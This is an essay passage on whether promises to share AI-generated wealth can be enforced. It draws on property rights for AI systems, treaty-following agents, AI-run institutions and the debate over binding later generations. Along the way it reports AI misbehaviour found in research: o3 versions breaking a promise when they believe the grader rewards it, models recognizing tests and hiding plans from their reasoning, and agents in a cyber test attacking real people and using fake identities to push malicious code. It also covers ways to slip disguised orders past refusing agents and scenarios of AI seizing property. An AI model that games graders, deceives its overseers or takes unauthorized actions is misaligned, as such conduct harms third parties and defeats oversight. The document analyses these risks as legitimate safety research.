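Suppose a powerful group owns everything except a part *x* of the world's wealth, which belongs to the beneficiaries of a promise. If the group seizes that part, its members may start to worry about their own property, invest less and spend more on guarding what they have. Let *L* be the part of all wealth that this destroys. The group owned 1 − *x* before the seizure and owns 1 − *L* afterward, so it gains only if

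*L* < *x*.

If the beneficiaries own 10% of the world's wealth, seizing their share is profitable unless it destroys at least 10% of that wealth. If they own 0.1%, a loss of 0.1% is enough to make the seizure a mistake. Small claims are therefore easier to protect this way, as long as taking them alarms the other owners.

### Open global investment

Bostrom relies on this idea in his open global investment model. One or more companies would develop advanced AI under their government's safety rules, and people worldwide could buy shares. He thinks this is roughly the situation already, since Alphabet and Meta are listed companies.

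In his fullest example, an American company issues three kinds of share, which all earn profits but carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part.

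The American government would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Its leaders would repeat these pledges from time to time and ideally write them into laws and treaties. The company could make the promises harder to break, for example by building data centers abroad and putting some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies. Bostrom suggests copying oil and mining companies, which take similar precautions in unstable countries.

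He also expects influential shareholders to defend the company. Arms makers win political support by spreading their factories across important districts, but an AI company would employ few people for its size, and voters may blame it for lost jobs. Politicians and business leaders who owned its shares would lose money if the government took it over, and they might also fear wider attacks on property, including their own. Multinationals sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason.

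### Compared with a national project

Bostrom argues that this model would also be more equal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He roughly estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If the United States nationalized AI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be

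1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Other countries would also tax their residents' dividends, which would spread the gains further.

The difference is small, and either way the poor would own almost nothing. Bostrom replies that most realistic alternatives would give them even less, and that governments, religious organizations and charities could buy shares for them. But if our AI company were worth $3 trillion, 1% of it would cost $30 billion. Even if the company then made $1 trillion a year in profit and paid out all of it, that stake would bring the poorer half of the world only $2.50 a person each year.

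A gift would do more for equality. If a tenth of the profits went equally to everyone and the rest were divided according to present shareholdings, the coefficient would fall from about 0.91 to 0.82. The gift would also reach people who can't afford shares, and richer shareholders might help protect it.

Bostrom accepts that China may develop its own AI even if it owns shares in American companies, because the United States could refuse to sell it the best systems. But he argues that China would have even more reason to do so if it were shut out completely, and that a stake might make it race a little less hard. He also accepts that weak investor protection in China makes the model less likely to work with a Chinese company, though he would still prefer such a company to a Chinese government project.

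### Whether a government can promise restraint

The most serious objection is that no government can be trusted to leave such a valuable company alone. In a later version of his paper, Bostrom himself gives examples of broken American promises. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy afterward unless both chose to stop, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized them in 1876–77, after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused it because they want the land.

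Bostrom uses these cases to question whether a treaty would be more reliable than ordinary property law. He also points out that investors still readily buy American government bonds. But a government that AI had made rich might no longer need to borrow, which would remove one reason to repay its debts.

The seizure of the Black Hills also shows a weakness in the idea that the powerful will defend everyone's property. Mine owners made fortunes there, and other Americans' land remained as secure as before. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned companies and auctioned off Bayer's American business, but other investors didn't conclude that their own property was in danger.

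Wellhausen (2015), in *Investor–State Disputes*, finds a similar pattern in developing countries between 1990 and 2008. Foreign companies were likely to leave or invest elsewhere when a government broke a contract with a company from their own country, but not when the company came from another country. Governments with investors from a wider mix of countries could break contracts more freely, because breaking one with a company of one nationality was unlikely to drive away the others.

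Wellhausen's *The Shield of Nationality* describes how Ukraine closed all its gambling halls in 2009 after a fatal fire in a Russian-owned one. Almost half were open again a day after the ban took effect, because officials enforced it selectively, in favor of Russian and Ukrainian companies. An Estonian company with 24 casinos gave up after 27 days and put its losses at about $28 million.

This is a problem for Bostrom's proposal, since a government could target shareholders from a hundred countries one nationality at a time. But Wellhausen studied separate businesses, whereas Bostrom's investors would own the same company and would all suffer if the government nationalized it. A law that canceled only Kenyan shares would still alarm far fewer of them. Pooling American pensions and foreigners' shares in one fund would make such a law harder to apply, although the government could still order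 the fund to stop paying its Kenyan members.

### AI systems that own property

If AI systems became the powerful party, people could try to give them a stake in the rules too. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, the law professor Peter Salib argues that how AI systems treat us will depend partly on the legal status we give them.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the present law, under which AI systems are their makers' property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would then have reason to resist, and people would have reason to move against it first. Some made-up payoffs show the problem:

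| What one side does | Its payoff if the other side keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps the peace, without trade | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace, with trade | 15 | 0 |
| Attacks | 8 | 1 |

Without trade, people and AI systems would each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer peace to war. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. A single contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But the two sides could make billions of smaller exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and peace would then be worth more to each than a successful attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

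People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI system that is better at everything might leave some tasks to people, because its own time would be worth more on other tasks. That is true, but the system might pay less for the work than a person needs to live on, or it might gain more by taking the person's land than by hiring them.

AI systems might also come to own nearly everything, as a commenter on the forum version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* suggests. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes taxing large fortunes whether people or AI systems own them. It says people would at first have less if AI systems kept some of what they produced, but expects faster growth to make up the loss, because forced workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything. If AI systems kept half, output would have to double before people broke even.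 Our company's promised tenth would shrink in the same way unless the promise also covered what its AI systems earned.

### If people have nothing to sell

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks AI systems might respect people's property even if people did no useful work and lived off what they owned. His argument has four premises:

1. Many AI systems own property, and none can take over alone.
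2. They don't coordinate so well that they can do without property rights.
3. If some of them took people's property, others would expect to lose their own one day.
4. The damage from that would cost them more than people's property is worth.

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaskans' property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the law and would easily win a war. But that property is less than 1% of American wealth, so if seizing it made people even slightly less confident in their own property, the other states would lose more than they gained. He also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. However, a civil war caused some of that collapse, and the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of taking it from one group.

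Assadi accepts that the first premise would fail if one AI system, or a closely coordinated group, quickly outgrew the rest of the economy. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement that could cause this at 5–10%. That estimate dates from around the start of 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. He defends the second premise by pointing out that AI systems might still hide information from one another or break their deals. Even an AI built jointly to enforce an agreement could contain a flaw that one side planted.

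### Drawing the line at people

The third premise is the weakest, because AI systems could respect one another's property and still ignore ours. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems would value legal rights partly as protection against each other, but they could get that protection from rights that cover only AI systems.

In AXRP's *48*, Assadi defends his argument against the host, Daniel Filan, who suggests that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that most AI systems would expect newer ones to replace them, and then to live off their savings too. Even if the best systems had no such fear, the weaker ones might refuse to work. Filan then imagines the best systems doing 60% of the work and the weaker ones 40%. The best could seize the weaker systems' computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might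 threaten to destroy the computers first.

These replies work against a rule about usefulness, but no AI system has to worry that it will one day become human. Filan points out that people who expect to share the world with smarter AI still eat pigs, despite the precedent this sets. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about that precedent, and that pigs don't respect such a rule either. But the companies Wellhausen studied had good reason to think about precedents, yet they mostly ignored contracts broken with companies from other countries.

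Assadi's better reply is that the division between people and AI may not matter much if both work in the same organizations for decades. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would make it matter more, and compares this with slave revolts that turned into massacres of free people. The beneficiaries could weaken the division further by letting AI systems invest in their fund, so that anyone who seized it would also be robbing other AI systems.

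### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conqueror's interest. British settlers came to the island in the early nineteenth century, killed many of its people in a short war and moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Assadi argues that AI might be different because the Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, which left an enormous gap in technology, and because they had no shared legal system with the British or any authorities to negotiate with.

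The last point is doubtful. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. The colony had meanwhile given much of the land to settlers, whose own titles stayed secure. In the earlier condition, *L* was close to zero for the people with power.

The Cherokees of Georgia shared institutions with the people who dispossessed them. They had adopted American farming methods and an American-style government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The United States still drove them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and fought costly wars instead. But the removal didn't make white landowners in Georgia fear for their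 own farms.

### Taking only a part

Conquerors usually leave people some of their property. According to Assadi, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until an adviser suggested taxing them instead. He also thinks Thomas Jefferson's policy toward the Cherokees was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. Jefferson wanted to get them to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to pressure them into giving up most of the rest.

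Assadi is mainly trying to prevent extinction and total dispossession, so he can count an outcome like Jefferson's as a partial success. But that outcome would still break a promise to share benefits. If our company owed people a tenth of its profits and AI systems let them keep a hundredth, they would lose most of what they were owed.

Taking part of people's shares may also cause much less alarm than taking all of them. Every property system allows taxes, so a new tax on shares owned by people might not make AI systems worry about their own. Yet a tax of 3% a year would halve people's holdings in about 23 years. Requiring any such tax to apply equally to AI owners would help, as long as enough of them had a lot to lose.

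Property rights might also affect how companies build AI. Assadi argues that if AI systems could keep their wages, companies would profit only from systems that chose to pay them back, which would give companies a commercial reason to train AI with the right goals. Filan objects that property rights would matter much less if companies could do that, because they could train AI systems to do whatever people wanted. Assadi replies that later generations of AI may drift away from those goals, and people would then need property rights as a second defense.

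## Building the promise into AI systems

If companies could train AI systems to do whatever people wanted, as Filan imagined, they could train them to keep a promise. The devices described so far mostly rely on an outsider to restrain the stronger party, such as a judge, a custodian or a foreign government with a switch. Training would instead shape the AI systems that the stronger party uses to act. A board that wants to stop paying a tenth of the company's profits needs someone to cancel the transfer, and a government that wants to protect the board needs officials and perhaps soldiers. If AI systems did all that work, they could refuse, no matter how weak outsiders had become. The training would still matter if AI systems took power themselves, because it would affect their goals.

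Without such training, AI makes refusal rarer. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns about "henchmen", AI agents that are loyal to their principal and indifferent to the law. Scruples or fear of prosecution under the next government may lead a human official to refuse or to talk to a newspaper. A henchman has neither motive and may be better at hiding what it did. The paper cites experiments in which people tried to get humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied much more often.

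### Agents that follow a treaty

The paper's remedy builds on law-following AI, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent would carry out a state's orders unless the goal, or a step towards it, would breach a named treaty. The treaty's text would limit what the agent was willing to do, much as AI companies already train their models on written rules. The agent wouldn't need to respect the treaty, fear punishment or be a legal person.

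Before acting, the agent would work through the legal question in writing:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or the plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what the words could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty names.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
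5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Fully analyzing every act would take too much computing power. The agent could reserve full analysis for doubtful cases and reuse the reasoning from similar ones.

Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty starts from the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of its purpose, and also considers how the parties have since applied it. A state could exploit the rule about later practice by filling the internet with false accounts of what the parties had done. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of a pro-Russian network that did something similar with news, publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A treaty could require agents to trust only authenticated records.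 It could also define its own terms and let a human tribunal settle their meaning, including by ruling on hypothetical cases before real ones arise.

States may also want their agents to behave like government lawyers, who look for the most favorable reading they can defend. If our company made $1 trillion in profits a year, a reading of "profit" that left out a fifth of it would save the company $20 billion a year. The treaty would have to require agents to use the reading a neutral judge would choose.

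*Treaty-Following AI* mentions benefit sharing as one use for AI agents that obey a treaty. Such agents could turn a promise to share into a "(potentially) nearly irrevocable" commitment. Both qualifications are needed, since the paper concedes that current agents are too unreliable for the scheme. Legal skill is unlikely to be the lasting obstacle. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading moot court in international law, and received average to superior scores despite weak substantive analysis. Models have improved a great deal since.

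### From the promise to a refused order

Suppose the home country of our AI company has signed a treaty with this clause: "By March 31 each year, the company shall pay one tenth of the previous year's profit into the beneficiaries' fund." Profits reach $1 trillion. A new board wants to keep the $100 billion owed to the fund, and the government supports it. The board tells the AI agent that runs the company's treasury to cancel the transfer. The agent finds the clause, sees only one plausible reading, and refuses.

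The board could evade the promise more easily by giving no order at all. An agent that only refuses forbidden acts would go on paying salaries and dividends while the $100 billion sat in the company's account. The drafters could close this gap by forbidding other acts until the payment is made: "After March 31, no agent may pay a dividend or fund new construction until the fund has received its tenth." The board could still give the agent's treasury work to a few human accountants. So the clause has to bind the agents that the company can't do without, such as those that design its chips and run its data centers, and require them to stop work until the fund is paid.

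The board might then split the scheme into harmless-looking pieces. One agent sells computing power to a subsidiary at a low price, another records the loss, and a third approves the accounts. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent in such a team may decide that its own step is legal and that the others are responsible for any breach. At least one agent would have to review the transactions as a whole.

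The board could also keep trying. If the agent catches 95% of disguised orders and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses all of them is about 36% after 20 attempts (0.95²⁰) and below 1% after 100. Requiring three independent agents to approve every order would reduce the chance of a disguised order getting through to one in 8,000, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to about 1%. But three copies of one model are not independent, because wording that gets past one will probably get past the others.

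Most treaties between states place no direct duties on companies. An agent might also conclude on its own that a treaty doesn't bind it, because it hasn't signed the treaty and isn't an official of a state that has. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests naming the agents in the treaty and making states answerable for what the agents do. The paper is mainly about agents that governments deploy, so for our company the treaty would also have to oblige the home country to require treaty-following agents in private business. Otherwise the government could pass any forbidden task to a contractor.

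### An institution run by AI

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a more ambitious arrangement, in which AI systems run an entire institution in pursuit of a fixed goal. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

The institution would store its goal in an AI system as well as in a document. Written rules give little help with cases nobody foresaw. For example, if a company's robots build a city that the company uses but doesn't sell, does the city's value count as profit? An AI system could discuss such cases at length with the people who made the promise, until it could answer new ones as they would have, and its designers would then save the system.

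A saved mind is a file, so the institution could keep copies all over the world and replace any that were lost. Error-correcting codes would prevent the files from decaying. Computers can also protect long calculations by doing each step several times and taking the most common answer. The extra hardware this needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing the steps from a billion to a million billion would require only about two-thirds more extra hardware. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the goal.

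When a hard question came up, the institution would start fresh copies of the saved mind and ask them to judge the question. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about their Constitution, and treating the answer as final.

The systems that do the daily work are harder to keep faithful, because they have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter what they want. Finnveden and colleagues propose several precautions:

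- The institution often resets working systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
- Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have had less chance to change.
- Several judges hear the same evidence in different orders, to see whether they still agree.
- Where drift is random, many systems with slightly different histories decide by majority vote.

A vote can't correct a mistake that all the copies share from the start. A very cautious institution could also forbid its systems to consider an argument that kept dividing the judges, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology, which would leave everyone who came later worse off.

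Such an institution would avoid some of the ways other long-lived arrangements have failed, because its leaders wouldn't die and leave successors with different views, and its guards wouldn't join a coup. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They also suggest that powers with different values could design AI systems around a compromise and arm those systems to enforce it, which would solve the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

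They claim that this is feasible, but they don't predict that anyone will build such a thing. Its feasibility also depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They expect a dominant institution could manage this given enough time, since it could ban competing systems and use slow, expensive methods. But an institution that perfectly preserved its founders' bargain would also preserve the bargain's omissions. If the founding powers left out the promised tenth, the eight billion people who were owed it would have no later chance to get it added.

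### Systems that bind their owners

Two rivals might not need a whole institution to enforce a promise. In his Forethought paper on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests that each could hand some decisions to an AI system that would punish a breach even when punishment no longer served any purpose. He compares this with Dead Hand, the Soviet system for ensuring nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could answer a small breach with a small response.

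A party could also use such a system against itself. Moorhouse imagines AI-controlled systems that would damage their own side enough to make breaking the deal unattractive. Our company could install one that gradually switched off its machines when a payment was late. The company would not be able to bribe this system, as it might bribe the countries that host its data centers.

Alternatively, the two sides could build an enforcer together. Moorhouse describes an impartial military, strong enough to deter either side and controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. A world police force with human commanders would be the most valuable thing anyone could seize, but he thinks AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The two sides might also merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, until neither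 could easily act alone.

Distance makes this kind of enforcement more attractive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbors might not hear about it for millions of years. A promise to share the resources of space would therefore need a local enforcer.

Moorhouse is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold but is more hopeful than not. He worries that leaders may find these mechanisms too strange and untested to trust. The beneficiaries of our company's promise would also worry that an enforcer built by two powers would protect only the deal between those two. Other countries would need to help design the enforcer before it was built.

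### Whether training can instill the promise

All three designs assume that developers can give an AI system a lasting commitment to keep its word. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In capabilities training of this kind, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the model becomes more likely to do what scores well.

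The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the job. In about 300 trials for each copy, they broke the promise this often:

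| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it thought honesty would score well, but far less honest when it thought honesty would score badly. More training had made its promise-keeping depend on what it believed the grader would reward. A treasury agent like this might pay the promised tenth for years, then stop once it came to believe that its new owners rewarded something else.

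Companies also put the models they release through safety training, so these percentages don't measure how often a finished product would break a promise. But Højmark and colleagues explain that ordinary safety training may not remove the problem, because a model that aims for honesty and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as honesty scores well, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

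From July 25 to 28, 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute ran several newer models through 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. The models were in configurations that were not commercially available, and their safety filters were off. In 10 of the attempts, an AI agent acted without permission against real people or organizations on the internet (Schneier 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). These attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm (Willison 2026).

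The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and nobody had authorized them to attack strangers along the way. A treasury agent might similarly breach the treaty while pursuing another goal, even if it could explain the treaty perfectly.

### What outsiders could check

The beneficiaries would soon notice a missed payment, but they would much rather learn beforehand, while they still had some leverage, whether the company's agents would refuse to stop a payment. Asking the agents is little use if a model can recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

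Inspectors might instead read an agent's written reasoning, but it may not show how the agent reached its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which researchers penalized models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models learned to leave the plan out of their reasoning. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a less sinister mismatch. Models correctly described how a lawyer should identify customary international law, but had reached their own answers through a general search of the literature.

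Inspectors could also check which model is running by comparing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, with those of an approved copy. They could require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server that audits its legal judgments. These checks could show that the company hadn't secretly swapped the agent, but not that the approved agent would refuse the order.

A company or state might also keep an unrestricted system in a hidden data center. Hiding enough machines to run an economy would be difficult, but managing a treasury needs far fewer. Moorhouse acknowledges that a system that binds its owner moves the problem of trust back one step, since the other side must verify what the system is really for. Building the system jointly helps because each side can examine the design from the beginning, but each would still have to look for flaws the other had planted.

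### The argument over published rules

Even if the training worked, someone would still control the rules. The post *on owning galaxies*, which led to a long exchange about whether AI systems would respect old claims at all, argues against people who expect to trade AI shares for moons and galaxies one day. In its example, a chief executive has made a powerful AI loyal to himself, and the board points out that it has the legal right to remove him. The post argues that he probably would not step down. An AI with its own goals would respect the board's legal right no more than he would, and it could probably trick people into signing away what they owned. Even a benevolent AI might ignore existing shareholdings, because it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

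Scott Alexander accepts that nobody will get anything if AI has the wrong goals. But he thinks there is a strong possibility that AI systems will keep following their companies' published rules in the spirit the companies intended. Those rules don't include helping the chief executive seize power, and the safety team, the shareholders and the government would all object to adding that. He expects there to be little time to change this approach before AI becomes superintelligent, so money and existing institutions might carry over.

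Alexander also thinks a secret rewrite would be hard to carry out. Sam Altman, for example, would have to replace OpenAI's safety researchers with people who were obedient and extremely competent, and have them alter every important model over several months without anyone leaking it. By Alexander's count, the last two or three safety teams criticized Altman, left and founded competitors.

Other participants reply that models already cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed their rules. One describes how a chief executive could avoid a long conspiracy. The company would train its models to obey whichever version of the rules carried its digital signature, and the chief executive would keep a copy of the signing key and replace the rules at the last moment. Another expects any group that took control through AI to divide the gains among its own members and ignore the shareholders.

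A commenter grants that a chief executive might be unable to turn the AI against the rest of the company, but asks whether the company as a whole could turn it against the rest of the world. This objection applies especially well to our company's promise, because shareholders, including any employees who own shares, would gain from keeping the $100 billion. Alexander's safeguard, the number of people who would have to approve a change, protects shareholders from the chief executive. It would protect the beneficiaries only if some of those people represented them.

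### What the companies' rulebooks provide

Neither of the two best-known rulebooks gives outsiders that power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under it, Claude must never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering, among other things, whether someone is gaining it fairly and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account. Anthropic writes that power grabs have always needed many people's cooperation, and wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

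That is close to the refusal a benefit-sharing promise needs, but it might not cover a broken promise. For example, a board that lawfully dropped a voluntary pledge would become richer without seizing control of anything. An AI system would have a stronger case for refusing if the board ignored a court order to pay. To be certain that the system would refuse, a company would have to write the promise into the rules.

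Anthropic also decides what the constitution contains and expects to revise it. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist retraining. This holds even if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. In that case, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the late 2025 version, developers and users cannot override the highest-ranking rules, but OpenAI can change them by publishing a new version. These rules include keeping humanity in control of how people use AI, and they forbid using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. But a model should not make a goal of evading shutdown or, in a phrase quoted in *on owning galaxies*, of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". A model could therefore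 decline to help the board hide a payment without trying to get the money from the board.

Both companies have good reason to keep their models correctable, because developers need to be able to retrain a model that has acquired bad goals. A model that resisted retraining to protect a promise might also resist for worse reasons. But a promise built into a correctable model lasts only as long as the people who can correct it want it to.

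One way around this would be to divide the authority to correct the model. Our company could agree to run its treasury agents only on approved weights, and to change those weights only with digital signatures from the company, the beneficiaries' fund and a tribunal. The model could still be corrected, but the board couldn't retrain it alone. The protection would depend on who held the signing keys and the machines, so the beneficiaries would face the familiar risks of custody, including the risk of one power pressuring all three signatories at once.

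They would also have to win the argument again for every new model. AI companies replace their models often, and each replacement would need the same training and checks. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting the current agents ensure that their successors obey the treaty. But the agents would then need wide access to AI development and authority over it. Most governments would probably refuse to grant this, and it would be dangerous if the agents had the wrong goals. The company could instead keep using a certified model unchanged, but it would soon want something more capable. The paper also suggests that leading developers agree on common rules for all their agents. This could reduce the temptation to switch, though a board could still commission a model from someone outside the agreement.

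### Whether a government would accept the limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a powerful state might react to AI systems that can refuse its orders. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

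On September 25, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

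A government that sees an American supplier's influence over its AI as a threat would probably be more alarmed if a foreign fund or tribunal had a say in how its AI agents behave. But a state that ratified a treaty would be choosing the limits itself, in return for something it wanted from other countries, whereas Anthropic wanted to place limits on a customer. The state might well accept limits on the agents that collect taxes and send payments, while keeping its military systems free of them.

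But that exemption could undo the promise. If the treasury agents refused to cancel the $100 billion transfer, the government could order its unrestricted military systems to seize the company's accounts. To prevent this, the treaty would have to bind the armed forces too, but the Pentagon would not accept even Anthropic's two restrictions.

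## The cost of promises that cannot be changed

AI agents that refused every order to stop a payment would also keep paying after the payment had become a mistake. Suppose our AI company promises an equal sum to every person, and courts later decide that AI systems are people too. If someone then made a hundred copies of an AI system for each human, each person's share would fall from $12 a year to about 12 cents. The people who wrote the promise might all agree that they never meant this, but agents bound to its exact wording would still divide the money that way.

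The case against making such promises durable rests on three claims:

1. The people who write the terms know very little about the world in which the terms will apply.
2. If nobody can change the terms, every mistake in them is permanent.
3. People who live later have a right to govern themselves.

Moorhouse favors early deals in his Forethought paper, but he takes seriously the problem that people may not understand what they are giving up. He compares this with the reason we don't let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts. He accepts that some people will lose fair bets, just as anyone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money in hindsight, but he worries about people who later realize that their reasoning was bad from the start. Someone might sell a claim on future wealth because they can't imagine what they would do with it. Today they could work to earn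 some of it back, but they may not be able to once AI does most of the work.

### Whether the dead may bind the living

Jefferson made the claim about self-government in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. He argued that no generation may bind the next, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its income without owning it outright. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. The majority that agreed to a debt, a law or a constitution would then no longer exist, so he thought all three should lapse.

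Jefferson imagined a generation of French people borrowing money from Genoa, spending it on food and drink, and paying no interest for 19 years. Under the loan's terms, their successors would then pay 12⅝% of the original sum every year forever, which is equivalent to 5% interest on the debt after 19 years of unpaid interest had been added to it. He thought the successors would owe nothing.

Our company's promise would treat later generations much better than that loan would. Most people born later would receive money, and only the company's later owners would have to pay. Jefferson's objection applies more to other terms that the founders might fix, such as who counts as a person or what recipients may spend the money on. He also based his figure of 19 years on how fast voters die, but terms may go out of date sooner. If the company's profits grew a hundredfold in five years, the terms might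 need changing while nearly everyone who had agreed to them was still alive.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the living also inherit what the dead have built, and may owe something in return. A debt that paid for repelling an invasion, for example, benefits people not yet born. His test was whether the dead had asked for more than they handed over. The later owners of our company could hardly complain on that ground, because they would keep nine-tenths of the profits of a business that other people started.

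Any promise worth having limits its maker later, but without one, whoever has become strongest gets to choose, rather than later generations. Jefferson's own argument helps to show why. He preferred laws that expire to laws that a majority can repeal, because bribery, factions and unequal representation often keep a majority from repealing a bad law. Madison answered that the same obstacles could keep a majority from renewing a good one. If our company's promise lapsed every 19 years, the company would only have to block the renewal to escape it.

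*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the AI-run institutions it describes could preserve badly chosen values, but also that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive.

### Hard to break, hard to amend, fixed in content

People who argue about durable promises often confuse three properties. A promise is hard to break if the stronger party can't back out on its own. It is hard to amend if the parties can't easily change the terms even when they all want to. It is fixed in content if what it requires doesn't change with events. A promise to pay $12 a year is fixed in this sense, but a promise to pay a tenth of profits isn't, because the payment rises when profits do.

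A promise that is hard to break doesn't have to be hard to amend or fixed in content. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that stays stable unless certain people decide to change it. A charitable trust works a little like this, since the giver can't take the property back but a court can change the trust's purpose under the cy-près doctrine. Our company could likewise promise a tenth of its profits and allow changes to the terms only if both the company and a council elected by the beneficiaries agree. Germany's right to a minimum standard of living is different because politicians can adjust the amount but can't amend the right away.

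The objection from ignorance therefore applies mostly to promises that are hard to amend and fixed in content. But easy amendment is also dangerous, because a party that can frighten or bribe the council can get its consent and call the result an amendment. The rich countries that disliked the 1982 rules on seabed mining stayed out until the other countries agreed to give up most of the money, so they never had to break the rules.

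Our company's promise could make this harder by letting the two sides raise the payment immediately but requiring two councils, elected five years apart, to approve a cut. The company would have to keep up the pressure for five years. But a company in real trouble would also have to wait five years for relief.

### Review dates

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. The original signatories, and other members that do substantial research there, can amend it at any time if they all agree. Once the treaty had been in force for 30 years, any of these states could also call a conference to review it. A majority at such a conference can approve changes, but all of these states must ratify them. If they haven't done so within two years, any member may give notice and leave two years later.

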